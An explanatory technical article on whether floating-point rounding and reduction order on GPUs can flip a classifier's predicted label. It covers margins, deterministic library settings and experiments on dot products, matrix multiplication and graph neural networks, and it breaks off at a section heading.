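# Can hardware-level nondeterminism alone change a classifier's prediction on a fixed input?

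## How the order of addition can reach a prediction

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute a score for every class through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers in that chain, called the model's parameters, and they stay fixed afterward. In theory, the same input therefore always gets the same scores and the same class.

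On real hardware, the scores for the same input can differ. Graphics processing units (GPUs) and other accelerators divide each long sum among many parallel threads, and the order in which the partial sums are combined can vary. Because the processor rounds after every addition, a different order can give a different total. People usually call this variation hardware-level nondeterminism, although some of it is repeatable and only looks random from outside. The differences tend to be tiny, but the prediction is a discrete class, so it either stays the same or changes completely. A change of predicted class for the same input and the same parameters is called a flip.

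Changed predictions matter wherever results must be repeatable. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, cite cases in which run-to-run differences prevented the release of reproducible commercial products for medical diagnosis and autonomous driving. Rounding alone can change a prediction if the two leading classes are nearly tied. How close their scores must be depends on the number format and on what changed the order of addition.

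### Rounding and the order of a sum

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction with a fixed number of bits, much as scientific notation writes 1,230 as 1.23 × 10³. Most arithmetic results do not fit into the fraction, so the processor rounds each one to the nearest representable number. If two are equally near, it chooses the one whose last bit is 0. The gap between adjacent representable numbers is called a unit in the last place, or ULP. This gap doubles at every power of two, so large representable numbers are further apart than small ones.

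Floating-point addition is non-associative, meaning that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), because each intermediate result is rounded. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) illustrate this in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* with a decimal format that has one significant digit. The format can represent every whole number up to 10, but only the multiples of ten between 10 and 100. Suppose we add 7, 4 and −5 in this format. From the left, 7 + 4 is 11, which rounds to 10, and 10 − 5 is 5. From the right, 4 − 5 is −1, and 7 − 1 is 6, which is the exact answer.

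The ordinary 32-bit format, fp32, has the same property on a finer scale. *Floating Point and IEEE 754 Compliance for NVIDIA GPUs*, a white paper from NVIDIA, gives an example that adds the fp32 numbers just above 2, 1 and 8, in that order. Their exact sum is 1.375 ULPs above 11, where a ULP is about one millionth. Adding the first two numbers first gives 11 plus two ULPs, while adding the last two first gives 11 plus one ULP, which is closer to the exact sum. Both answers comply with IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, and every compliant CPU or GPU gives the same result for each order. The individual additions are therefore not random, and the result varies only with the reduction order, the order in which the processor adds the terms.

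The basic operation of a neural network is the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers term by term and adds up the products. The products can be added in different orders. For lists of four, a simple loop computes ((a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) + a₃b₃) + a₄b₄, while a parallel program computes (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) + (a₃b₃ + a₄b₄) so that two threads can work at once. With thousands of terms and hundreds of threads, there are an enormous number of possible bracketings, and changing the number of threads changes which one the program uses.

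The resulting errors are small in the longer formats. Shanmugavelu and colleagues summed lists of random numbers in the 64-bit format, fp64, then shuffled the lists and summed them again. The two totals differed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for 100 numbers and by up to 4 × 10⁻¹³ for a million. But neural networks rarely run in fp64. Many use a 16-bit format, fp16 or bf16, to save time and memory. While fp64 keeps 52 fraction bits and fp32 keeps 23, fp16 keeps 10, and bf16 keeps 7 so that it can cover a wider range of exponents.

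### From logits to a label

The last layer of a classifier usually computes one dot product per class. Each result is that class's logit, or raw score, and the class with the highest logit becomes the prediction. Many programs also turn the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides exp(z) for each class by the sum of exp(z) over all classes. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so it doesn't change the prediction.

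The margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest logits. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives a photograph logits of 2.31 for "cat" and 2.29 for "dog". The margin is 0.02, and softmax gives probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5%. The classifier outputs the label "cat", which doesn't show how close the decision was. The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the two highest logits are equal, and this photograph lies close to it.

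Rounding errors from the early layers pass through all the later layers before reaching the logits, and those layers can shrink or enlarge the errors. The final logits may therefore differ by much more than one ULP between two executions. The size of the difference has to be measured for each model.

### Four sources of variation

In an atomic addition, parallel threads add to one memory cell in whatever order they arrive. That order depends on how the hardware schedules the threads, so both the order and the total can change each time the program runs. This can happen on a CPU as well as a GPU. When Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran the same unordered parallel sum ten times on a CPU, they got five different totals, which agreed in their first 15 digits. When they forced the order, all ten runs gave the same total. Getting different results from the same computation on the same device with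 the same settings is called run-to-run variation, and it is what most people think of as nondeterminism.

Atomic additions are more common in training than in prediction. *Odds and Ends*, a section of NVIDIA's documentation for version 9.10.2 of its neural-network library cuDNN, lists the routines in which atomic operations keep results from repeating exactly. All of them compute gradients or a training loss, which a trained classifier doesn't need to make predictions. Some models, including graph neural networks, do add numbers in no fixed order when they predict.

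A convolution, the main operation of most image classifiers, slides a small filter over an image. Software can compute it by several methods (as one large matrix multiplication, by the Winograd method or through a Fourier transform), and these round differently. The fastest method depends on the sizes involved, so some frameworks time the candidates when a program starts and use the fastest from then on. Schlögl and colleagues found that TensorFlow 2.5, the framework they examined, timed each candidate only once. A momentary delay on the data bus could therefore change which method it chose. The choice stays fixed within a session, so repeated runs can agree to the last bit, but the results may change after the program restarts.

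**Batch size.** Programs normally process inputs in groups, or batches. The software library picks a kernel, a GPU program for one operation such as a matrix multiplication, partly by the shape of the batch, and different kernels divide their sums differently. An input can therefore get slightly different logits alone than in a batch with 31 others, even though no operation mixes its numbers with theirs. *Numerical accuracy* (2021), from the widely used neural-network library PyTorch, states that the first element of a batched matrix product need not match, bit for bit, the same product computed separately. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people's requests arrive at that moment, so a user who sends the same sentence twice may see two different scores.

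**Running the classifier on a different device** can change the reduction order, because processors differ in how many threads they run and how many numbers each instruction handles. A GPU program might use blocks of 128 threads, while its CPU counterpart uses 4 threads in total. Some processors also have a fused multiply-add, which computes x × y + z with one rounding instead of two. NVIDIA's white paper gives the example of x² − 1 for x = 1.0008, with four digits kept after the decimal point. The fused operation gives 1.6006 × 10⁻³, and separate operations give 1.6000 × 10⁻³ (the white paper misprints both exponents as −4). Changing devices can also lower the precision without warning. On NVIDIA GPUs of the Ampere generation and later, PyTorch by default lets fp32 convolutions use a mode called TF32, which uses only the first 10 fraction bits of each input.

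Which of these count as nondeterminism depends on what is held fixed. Schlögl and colleagues call inference deterministic if the same input, model and platform always produce the same output, and consistent if the output is also the same across platforms. By that definition, atomic additions are nondeterministic. So is the choice of algorithm at the start of a session, because it can vary while the input, model and platform stay the same, even though each algorithm may be exactly repeatable once chosen. A change of device breaks consistency but not determinism.

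Batch size is harder to classify as nondeterminism, because repeated runs of the same batch can give bitwise identical results. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) reports this for every configuration tested and describes its text classifiers as deterministic but not invariant. The models lacked batch invariance, the property that an input's result does not depend on how many other inputs are processed with it. An engineer who sees the batch can recognize this as an ordinary effect of a changed setting, but a user who sees only a sentence and a label cannot distinguish it from chance. Strictly, only atomic additions and session-dependent algorithm choice count as nondeterminism, but a question about "a fixed input" usually comes from someone in the user's position, for whom all four sources are relevant.

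Hardware faults, such as a failing memory cell that flips a stored bit, can also change a prediction, but they are malfunctions unrelated to rounding.

### How close the two classes must be

A short argument shows which inputs are at risk. Let m be the margin in one execution, and suppose that in another execution no logit moves by more than e. The winner's logit can fall by at most e, and any rival's can rise by at most e. The gap between them is then still at least m − 2e. If m is greater than 2e, the gap stays positive and the winner still wins. A flip therefore requires

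m ≤ 2e.

Kasa and colleagues prove this. They also prove a version for probabilities, in which the prediction can flip only if the gap between the two largest probabilities is at most the sum of the absolute changes in probability across all classes.

The condition is necessary for a flip but far from sufficient. To use up the full 2e, the winner must fall by e and a rival must rise by e. If rounding raises all the logits by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. Kasa and colleagues therefore give a sharper condition, which replaces 2e with the difference between the largest and smallest changes among the logits (counting a fall as negative). Neither condition provides the value of e. Certifying a particular prediction as safe before the second execution requires a bound on e, and a useful bound is hard to find for a deep network. The inequality holds whatever causes the logits to change,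 including an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that someone chooses to make a classifier err, where e can be far larger.

The photograph with logits 2.31 and 2.29 shows how much depends on the format.

| Format | Fraction bits | Gap between neighbouring numbers from 2 to 4 | Steps between 2.31 and 2.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp64 | 52 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 45 trillion |
| fp32 | 23 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | about 84,000 |
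| fp16 | 10 | 0.00195 | 11 |
| bf16 | 7 | 0.0156 | 1 |

In fp32, a flip needs e to be at least 0.01, so at least one of the two logits has to move by about 42,000 steps. Reordering a sum shifts only the last few bits, which is far too small a change. In bf16, the two logits become 2.3125 and 2.2969, which are adjacent bf16 values, so the margin is 0.0156. If each logit can move by one step, 2e is 0.0313, which is larger than the margin, so the condition for a flip holds. If "cat" moves down one step, the logits tie, and if "dog" also moves up one step, their order reverses.

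GPUs usually keep the running total of a 16-bit matrix multiplication in fp32, but the hardware rounds the final total to bf16, so a different order of addition can move the result by a whole bf16 step. For example, 2.2969 and 2.3125 are neighboring bf16 numbers, and the halfway point between them is 2.3047. A total slightly above that point rounds to 2.3125, and a total slightly below it rounds to 2.2969, so two totals that differ in the seventh decimal place can end up 0.0156 apart. Most totals are not that close to a halfway point and round to the same number in either order. But a network rounds many intermediate results before it produces its logits, and each one that rounds differently passes a difference of a full bf16 step to the next layer. Some GPUs also reduce the precision of the running totals to gain speed, which PyTorch permits by default for bf16.

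Coarse formats also produce exact ties. Logits of 2.31 and 2.32 both become 2.3125 in bf16, so the program needs a rule to pick a winner, commonly the class that comes first in the list. With a fixed rule like this, identical logits always give the same label. But a change of one rounding step in either logit breaks the tie, and the label flips if the change favours the class that had lost it. The condition m ≤ 2e includes equality because when m = 2e the two scores can become exactly equal, and the tie may go to the rival.

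If two logits tied for the largest and a parallel program kept whichever it reached first, the predicted label could change between runs even if no logit did. PyTorch's developers do list the median on a GPU as nondeterministic when it also returns the median's position, presumably because several positions can hold the same value. Kasa and colleagues exclude such label changes from their proof by assuming one fixed rule for ties.

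### How often to expect a flip

The 2e condition concerns one input at a time. To estimate how many inputs flip, let d be the change in the margin between two executions, and suppose that d is small and as likely to be positive as negative. Half of the disturbances widen the gap and do no harm. A disturbance that narrows the gap by |d| flips exactly those inputs whose margin is smaller than |d|, and if margins near zero are spread evenly, the share of such inputs is |d| times the density of margins at zero. Averaging over all disturbances gives

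flip rate ≈ (density of margins at zero) × (mean size of d) ÷ 2.

Suppose that one input in a thousand has a margin below 0.02, which is a density of 0.05 per unit of logit. If reordering changes the margin by 10⁻⁶ on average, a plausible figure for fp32, the formula gives one flip in 40 million inputs. If it changes the margin by 0.01, as it might in bf16, the formula gives one in 4,000. These numbers are invented, but the ratio between the fp32 and bf16 figures is realistic and explains why experiments on similar models can report either no flips or a small, steady number of them.

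The density of margins depends on the model and the data, not the hardware. A confident classifier on an easy task leaves few inputs near the boundary, while a model that has to distinguish five grades of opinion leaves many. The size of d depends on the number format, the length of the sums and the source of variation. Neither is much use alone for predicting flips, because large disturbances flip nothing if every margin is wide, and small enough disturbances can leave predictions unchanged even when many inputs are nearly tied. Since a flip rate is a product of these two factors, one reported without the margins carries over poorly to another dataset.

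The formula does not require d to be normally distributed. This matters because Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that on an NVIDIA V100, the errors of sums built purely from atomic additions were not. The formula also does not require d to vary randomly between runs. When the cause is a new batch size or device, each input has its own fixed disturbance, and the average is over inputs. A more serious assumption is that margins are spread evenly near zero. Logits stored in bf16 have margins that take only discrete values, some of them exactly zero, so the estimate works for them only if the margins come from a higher-precision format or ties are counted separately.

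Test accuracy is a poor way to detect prediction changes caused by the order of addition. A classifier is often wrong anyway when its top scores are nearly tied, and a change from right to wrong can offset one from wrong to right.

### What deterministic settings guarantee

PyTorch and NVIDIA's libraries both have settings labelled deterministic, but these settings guarantee less than the label suggests. The main one in PyTorch is torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True). According to PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms*, it restricts the library to algorithms that always give the same output for the same input on the same software and hardware. PyTorch uses a repeatable version of an operation where it has one, as it does for GPU convolutions and for scatter_add and index_add, which collect many values into shared memory cells. Where it has none, as for a cumulative sum of floating-point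 numbers on a GPU, the program stops with an error. The setting also keeps PyTorch's compiler from choosing kernels by timing them when the choice would affect the numbers. According to the same page, the setting alone is not always enough to make an application reproducible, and it tends to slow programs down.

PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) describes two separate settings for convolutions. Setting torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark to False stops cuDNN from choosing an algorithm by timing the candidates, so it uses the same one in every session. That algorithm may still contain atomic additions. To exclude those, the user must also set torch.backends.cudnn.deterministic to True or call torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True).

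These PyTorch settings address run-to-run variation and the choice of algorithm in a new session. The developers say they don't guarantee identical results across releases, across platforms or between a CPU and a GPU. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes in batch size, because a larger batch is a different input to the kernel. Removing the effect of batch size requires batch-invariant kernels, which add up each input's terms in the same order regardless of batch size.

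Without the switch, an operation that gives repeatable results in one version of PyTorch may not in the next. When a user complained about this in the PyTorch forum thread *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, a contributor explained that PyTorch guarantees determinism for that operation only with the switch on, and agreed that the documentation needed correcting. By contrast, all four of PyTorch's implementations of attention, the central operation of language models, are deterministic in the forward pass, the part that produces a prediction. But they add in different orders, and PyTorch chooses among them while the program runs, so someone who wants identical bits has to fix the choice.

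NVIDIA's *CUBLAS Library*, the manual for version 13.3 of its linear-algebra library, guarantees that by default the library's routines, including matrix multiplication, give the same bits at every run on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of streaming multiprocessors, the units into which a GPU divides its work. The guarantee does not extend to a new version of the toolkit. It also lapses when a program runs several streams of work at once, because the library may then select other internal implementations to save time. With several streams, users can restore the guarantee by giving each stream its own workspace in memory or by setting the environment variable CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG. The instruction to set that variable appeared in older PyTorch documentation but is missing from the current page for the main switch, so users running several streams could miss the step.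 The guarantee also has exceptions for two optional features, an emulation of fp64 and a faster mode that uses atomic additions.

In its documentation for cuDNN 9.10.2, NVIDIA promised that most routines would produce bit-identical results on GPUs of the same architecture, but it made no such promise for any routine across architectures. NVIDIA has since removed this passage from the documentation page, so the promise is best treated as applying only to that version.

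Different GPUs can be made to return the same sum. *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* describes three levels of determinism for the summation routine in NVIDIA's CUDA Core Compute Libraries 3.1. The fastest level allows atomic additions and does not guarantee repeatable results. The default adds the numbers in a fixed tree, so thread timing does not affect the total, and repeated runs on one GPU match exactly. The strictest level sorts the numbers into a fixed set of exponent ranges before adding them, which gives the same total on any GPU but takes 20% to 30% longer on large sums. So far NVIDIA offers these levels only for reductions such as sums. A classifier also needs matrix multiplications and convolutions, for which neither cuBLAS nor cuDNN guarantees bitwise-identical results across architectures.

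## Single operations tested alone: a dot product and a matrix multiplication

A neural network chains so many sums that a changed label is hard to trace to any one of them. Two experiments avoided this problem by each testing a single operation. In the first, a dot product gave the same input different labels on different runs. In the second, a matrix multiplication gave the same label in all 10,000 comparisons. The results are compatible because the first experiment used inputs whose two classes were exactly tied, while the second drew its inputs at random.

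### A dot product on the decision boundary

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, built about the simplest classifier there is. It computes one dot product between the input x, a list of d = 1,000 numbers, and a fixed list n̂ of the same length. If the result is at least b, the input belongs to the positive class, and otherwise it belongs to the negative class. They set b to 0 and chose

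n̂ = (d − 1, −1, −1, …, −1) ÷ √(d(d − 1)).

The first entry is then 0.9995, and each of the other 999 is about −0.001. The vector n̂ has length 1, so n̂ · x is the distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. An input lies exactly on the boundary if its first coordinate equals the average of the other 999, because the first product then cancels the sum of the others.

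An input on the decision boundary has an exact score of 0, which counts as positive. If rounding pushes the score below 0, the label becomes negative. This classifier has only one score that can move and a fixed threshold, so instead of m ≤ 2e, a flip requires the distance from the boundary to be at most e. On the boundary that distance is 0, so an error of any size can be enough.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues drew boundary points from a normal distribution centered on the origin and first simulated the effect of reordering. They rearranged x and n̂ in the same way, which changes only the order in which the products are added, and computed the score for each arrangement. The scores ranged from about −3 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁹. They then repeated the computation 1,000 times on an NVIDIA H100 GPU with one fixed input, where the parallel threads determined the order of addition. The range was narrower,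 about ±0.9 × 10⁻⁹, but scores still fell on both sides of 0, so the same input received both labels on the same GPU.

They then moved the points away from the boundary in steps of 10⁻¹², up to 3,000 steps. (The paper prints the displacement as n·ε + n̂, which makes sense only as a move of n·ε in the direction of n̂.) Flips became rarer with distance and stopped after 2,400 steps (2.4 × 10⁻⁹) in the simulated orders and after 700 steps (0.7 × 10⁻⁹) in the real runs. Both distances are slightly below the largest errors on the boundary, as expected, because a point keeps its label once it is further away than the largest error toward the other side. The paper reports that some flips near these limits may occur only once in a thousand identical runs, so someone who repeats a prediction ten times could easily miss them.

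The simulation probably covered far fewer orders than the paper suggests. A list of 1,000 products has 1,000! possible orders, a number with 2,568 digits. According to the paper, the special form of n̂ cuts this to 1,000, but that requires the 999 small products to be equal, so that only the position of the large one matters. They aren't equal, because the last 999 coordinates of x are drawn from a normal distribution and so differ from one another. The figure of 3 × 10⁻⁹ is therefore the largest error among the orders tested, and another order may well produce a larger one. Points far enough from the boundary are certainly safe, but the experiment doesn't prove that 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ is far enough.

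The paper takes the narrower spread of the real runs as a sign that repeated runs may not use every possible order of addition. This is plausible, but the GPU may also have grouped the additions differently. If threads first add small groups of numbers and then combine the totals, each number goes through fewer roundings than in one long sum, so the errors are smaller in every order.

An ordinary classifier would probably not show this run-to-run variation in its last layer, because NVIDIA's standard matrix multiplication gives exactly the same result each time by default. Letting the order of additions vary also gains little speed. In their 2024 paper, Shanmugavelu and colleagues timed several ways to add about 4 million fp64 numbers on a GPU. On an NVIDIA V100, using only atomic additions took 135 times as long as the fastest method. That method added the numbers within each block in a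 fixed order, then combined the block totals with atomic additions. It beat the best fully repeatable method by only 0.2% on the V100 and 4.5% on the newer GH200.

### The reported errors are too large for fp64

The paper lists fp64 as the number format for this experiment, but errors of 3 × 10⁻⁹ seem too large for fp64, at least for inputs of ordinary size.

The largest relative error from rounding one result is called the unit roundoff, u. In fp64 it is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. As Hallman and Ipsen (2021), in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation Algorithms*, explain, the error of a sum depends on how many additions a term can pass through on its way to the total. If h is the largest such number, the error is at most about

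h × u × (sum of the absolute values of the terms).

When a program adds n terms one at a time, h is n − 1, which is 999 for this classifier. When it adds the terms in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, h is 10.

If the coordinates of x have a standard deviation of 1, their average absolute value is about 0.8, and the absolute values of the 999 small products add up to 999 × 0.001 × 0.8, or about 0.8. The large product adds only about 0.02, because the first coordinate is an average of many numbers and so is close to 0. The worst possible error in fp64 is therefore about 999 × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ × 0.8, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the reported error is more than 30,000 times larger.

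Actual errors should be even smaller, because some roundings go up and others down. Hallman and Ipsen also derive a probabilistic bound, which treats the rounding errors as random with mean zero and replaces the sum of the absolute values of the intermediate totals with the square root of the sum of their squares. The table applies both bounds to this dot product, assuming that the terms are added one at a time and the coordinates have standard deviation 1. These figures do not come from the paper on the classifier.

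| Format | Unit roundoff | Worst possible error | Error that 99.9% of sums stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp64 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| fp32 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| fp16 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.4 | 1 × 10⁻³ |

(In fp16 the worst-case bound is half as large as the absolute values of all the products together. Hallman (2021), in *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums*, warns that such bounds can be entirely uninformative for moderately large sums in 16-bit formats.)

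Measurements agree with the fp64 row. In their 2024 paper, Shanmugavelu and colleagues shuffled 1,000 fp64 numbers with a standard deviation of 1, which changed the sum by 2 to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. That change is only about a millionth of 3 × 10⁻⁹, even though the numbers were about a thousand times larger than the small products in the linear classifier.

One possible explanation is that the inputs were much larger. Rounding errors grow in proportion to the numbers, so an fp64 error of 3 × 10⁻⁹ requires coordinates with a standard deviation of at least about 30,000, or closer to ten million if the errors partly cancel. The paper describes the distribution as normal and centered on the origin, but doesn't give its standard deviation.

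Another explanation is that the GPU added the numbers in fp32. With coordinates of standard deviation 1, adding in pairs in fp32 would typically give errors of a few billionths, which is about the right size. But fp32 fits badly with the steps of 10⁻¹². The first coordinate is typically around 0.03, where neighboring fp32 numbers are 2 to 4 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so a step of 10⁻¹² would normally be lost to rounding when the program added it to the coordinate. The steps would survive only if the program applied them elsewhere, for example to the threshold. A mislabeled plot is possible, because the paper reports that fp16, fp32 and fp64 all behaved similarly, with larger errors at lower precision.

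The distances of 2.4 and 0.7 × 10⁻⁹ are therefore not a reliable guide to other fp64 classifiers. The flips on the boundary are more reliable, because an error of 10⁻¹⁶ can change the prediction at an exact tie just as an error of 10⁻⁹ can.

### A matrix multiplication alone and in a batch

Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, changed the batch size instead of repeating the same run. The idea came from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a Thinking Machines blog post on why language models give varying answers. Each of the 10,000 trials multiplied a random input of 512 numbers by a random matrix with 1,024 columns, once alone and once as the first item in a batch of 16. The test used no trained classifier. It treated the input's 1,024 outputs as logits and took the largest as the predicted class.

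Some outputs differed because PyTorch can choose different kernels for the two computations. The root-mean-square difference, σ, was 1.17 × 10⁻³ in bf16 and 5.32 × 10⁻⁴ in fp16. The predicted class did not change in any trial in either format.

Yashwanth compared this with a common model of rounding errors, in which every logit receives its own independent Gaussian (normally distributed) error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A flip then requires the runner-up's error to exceed the winner's by more than the margin Δ. The difference between two independent errors is also Gaussian, with variance 2σ², so

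probability of a flip = Φ(−Δ ÷ (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. With the measured σ and the margins from the trials, this formula predicted flips in 1.36% of trials in bf16 and 0.17% in fp16.

For 10,000 trials, the model predicts 136 flips in bf16 and 17 in fp16, but none occurred. Even for fp16, the chance of that under the model is about 4 in 100 million, so the model is clearly wrong for this experiment. The true flip rate need not be zero, though, because seeing no flips in 10,000 independent trials is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.03% at the 95% confidence level.

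The paper's example of a flip contains an error that makes flips look easier than they are. The logits start at 2.31, 2.29 and 2.10 (the first two are the same as for the cat photograph) and change to 2.3099, 2.3103 and 2.10. The paper describes this as a deviation of 0.0002, but the second logit rises by 0.0203, about a hundred times as much. If no logit moved by more than 0.0002, the margin would stay above 0.019 and the label would not change. The Gaussian formula supports this, giving a flip probability below 10⁻³³ for a margin of 0.02 and the bf16 value of σ.

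### Why correlated noise does not explain the result

According to Yashwanth, there were no flips because the errors are correlated. If the logits rise and fall together, their values can change while their order stays the same. *Is GPU Numerical Noise Really Random?*, a version of the paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives the same explanation.

The evidence is a covariance matrix with 1,024 rows and columns. Each entry is the average product of two outputs' errors after subtracting each output's mean error, so the diagonal holds the variance of each output's error. If the errors are independent, the true covariance between two different outputs is 0. Yashwanth therefore summed the absolute values of all the entries and calculated the share off the diagonal. This off-diagonal ratio was 9% in bf16 and 47% in fp16. Yashwanth treats anything above about 1% as a sign of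 correlation.

But a covariance matrix estimated from a finite number of trials never has exact zeros off the diagonal, even for independent errors. The paper does not calculate what ratio independent Gaussian errors would produce, but it is easy to do. With N trials, each off-diagonal entry has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about σ²/√N, so its average absolute value is

σ² × √(2 ÷ (πN)) ≈ 0.008σ² for N = 10,000.

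That is small, but each row has 1,023 of these entries, which add up to about 8.2σ², against a single diagonal entry of σ². The expected ratio for independent Gaussian errors is therefore 8.2 ÷ 9.2, or 89%. Both reported ratios are much lower, so they are no evidence of correlation, but their low values do need explaining.

A likely reason is that most outputs did not change at all. If the GPU rounds to 16 bits only at the end, an output changes only when its two fp32 totals lie on opposite sides of a rounding point, and then by one ULP. Suppose this happens to each output independently with a small probability p, and let g be the size of the step. The variance of each output is then about pg². A product of two outputs' errors is nonzero only if both outputs change in the same trial, which has probability p², so if such coincidences are rare the average off-diagonal entry has an absolute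 value of about p²g². Leaving out a small correction for the subtracted means, the ratio should be

1,023p ÷ (1 + 1,023p).

Solving this for p gives one estimate, and σ gives a second, because σ² should equal p times the average squared step. The steps depend on the size of the outputs, and the paper describes the matrices only as random. If their entries were standard normal, a common default, the root-mean-square step would be about 0.13 in bf16 and 0.016 in fp16.

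| | bf16 | fp16 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported off-diagonal ratio | 9% | 47% |
| Ratio expected from independent Gaussian errors | 89% | 89% |
| Changed outputs per 10,000, estimated from the ratio | 1.0 | 8.7 |
| Changed outputs per 10,000, estimated from σ | 0.8 | 11 |

The two estimates agree well for such a simple model. They also differ between the formats by roughly the expected factor of eight. Rounding points are eight times as far apart in bf16 as in fp16, so a small difference between two totals should cross one about an eighth as often. Some correlation is still possible. A direct check would be to shuffle each output's errors among the trials, which destroys any correlation, and see whether the ratio falls.

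### Where the predicted flips came from

The same coarse steps explain why the Gaussian model predicted so many flips. With standard normal entries, the largest of the 1,024 outputs is typically around 70. Neighboring bf16 numbers are 0.5 apart between 64 and 128, and 0.25 apart just below 64. The margin is therefore either exactly 0 or at least 0.25, which is more than 200 times σ. The formula gives practically zero for any margin that large and Φ(0), or one half, for an exact tie, so almost all of the predicted flips must come from ties.

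The reported figures fit this well. A prediction of 1.36% implies ties in about 2.7% of the bf16 trials, close to the expected rate of about 3% for standard normal entries. The fp16 prediction is exactly one eighth of the bf16 prediction, and the rounding steps have the same ratio. If margins had been spread evenly instead, the prediction would have been proportional to σ, which is only 2.2 times as large in bf16 as in fp16.

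This is also a stronger objection to the correlation explanation than the off-diagonal ratio is. Unless the correlation were perfect, correlated Gaussian errors would still separate two tied logits, and each would be larger half the time, so replacing independent errors with correlated ones would leave the predicted 1.36% unchanged. In the actual computation, both tied logits nearly always stay exactly the same, so a program that always breaks ties the same way returns the same class.

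A tied pair flips only if one of the two logits changes in the direction that favors the rival class. In bf16, with ties in 2.7% of trials and changes in about one output per 10,000, this should happen about three times in a million trials. Pairs one step apart can also flip, if a change makes them equal and the tie is broken in the rival's favor, which might double the figure. The expected number of flips in 10,000 trials is still well below one. The estimate for fp16 is almost the same, because ties are eight times rarer but changes are about nine times as common. For a single operation with an fp32 running total, storing the result in fewer bits seems to make little difference to the flip rate. It matters more in a deep network, where these errors pass through many layers.

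The Gaussian model can work for other sums. In a 2024 paper, Shanmugavelu and colleagues took 100 lists of a million fp64 numbers and added up each list 10,000 times on a GPU. Blocks of threads added their own numbers in a fixed order, and atomic additions then combined the block totals. The errors approached a normal distribution, whose mean and width depended on the data and the GPU. The errors can form a bell curve because an fp64 total of a million numbers can take many nearby values, unlike a bf16 output that has either stayed the same or moved by one large step.

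### Chosen inputs and random inputs

The two experiments had different purposes. Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested whether the order of addition can change a label at all, and exact ties are the right inputs for that. They correctly write in their abstract that it is "sufficient to result in misclassification". In one version of the abstract, they add that the effect is particularly significant near the decision boundary. The version in the August 2025 listing omits this, so a reader could think the effect is more general than it is.

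Random inputs would almost never have produced a flip in their classifier. If the coordinates are standard normal, the exact score of a random input is also standard normal, and the chance that it lies within 3 × 10⁻⁹ of zero is about one in 400 million. With larger coordinates, the chance is even smaller. Ten thousand random inputs would almost certainly have produced no flips, as they did for Yashwanth.

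Selecting tied inputs would not have been enough to produce flips in the matrix multiplication. About 270 of the bf16 trials probably ended in a tie already, but Yashwanth compared only two results for each input, and each leading logit usually rounded to the same value both times. Producing a flip on purpose would also require an input for which the fp32 total of a leading logit lies close to a rounding point, so that a different order of addition changes the stored number. In the linear classifier, a change in the threads' order of addition only had to move the total across the threshold, and 1,000 runs gave this many chances to happen.

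## Graph neural networks whose sums have no fixed order

Most classifiers make predictions without atomic additions, so repeated runs on one GPU usually give bit-identical results. Graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, are a common exception. The usual software sums each node's inputs with atomic additions, in whatever order the parallel threads reach them. Graph neural networks are therefore a good test of whether run-to-run variation alone can change the labels that a complete neural network predicts.

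### How a node adds up its messages

Each node starts with a list of numbers that describes it. In every layer, it receives a message from each of its neighbors, combines the messages into a sum or a mean, and uses the result to update its own list. For GraphSAGE, a popular model of this kind, one layer can compute

new list of v = U(old list of v, mean of the old lists of v's neighbors),

where U is a function with trained parameters. The last layer's list contains the node's logits. Neighbors have no natural order, and in exact arithmetic the mean doesn't need one.

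Such models are usually built with PyTorch Geometric, an extension of PyTorch. According to PyTorch Geometric's *Memory-Efficient Aggregations*, the program computes one message for each edge of the graph, then calls the function scatter, which adds each message to the cells of the node that receives it. The code in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.utils._scatter* sets these cells to zero and uses the PyTorch operation scatter_add_ for both sums and means. On a GPU, scatter_add_ uses atomic additions by default, and PyTorch warns that it may be nondeterministic there. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the order of these additions depends on the GPU's warp scheduler, which decides which group of threads runs next.

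The sums are often short. CORA, a standard dataset for these models, consists of 2,708 scientific papers in seven classes. PyTorch Geometric stores its citations as 10,556 edges, or about four per paper. A node with one or two neighbors always gets the same sum from the same messages, because a + b equals b + a even in floating point. Three messages can give three different totals depending on their order, and four can give up to 12. Many nodes therefore can't vary in the first layer, but they can in later layers, because their neighbors' messages may already differ between runs. In a network with ten layers, a label depends on every paper within ten links.

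### Earlier measurements of PyTorch operations

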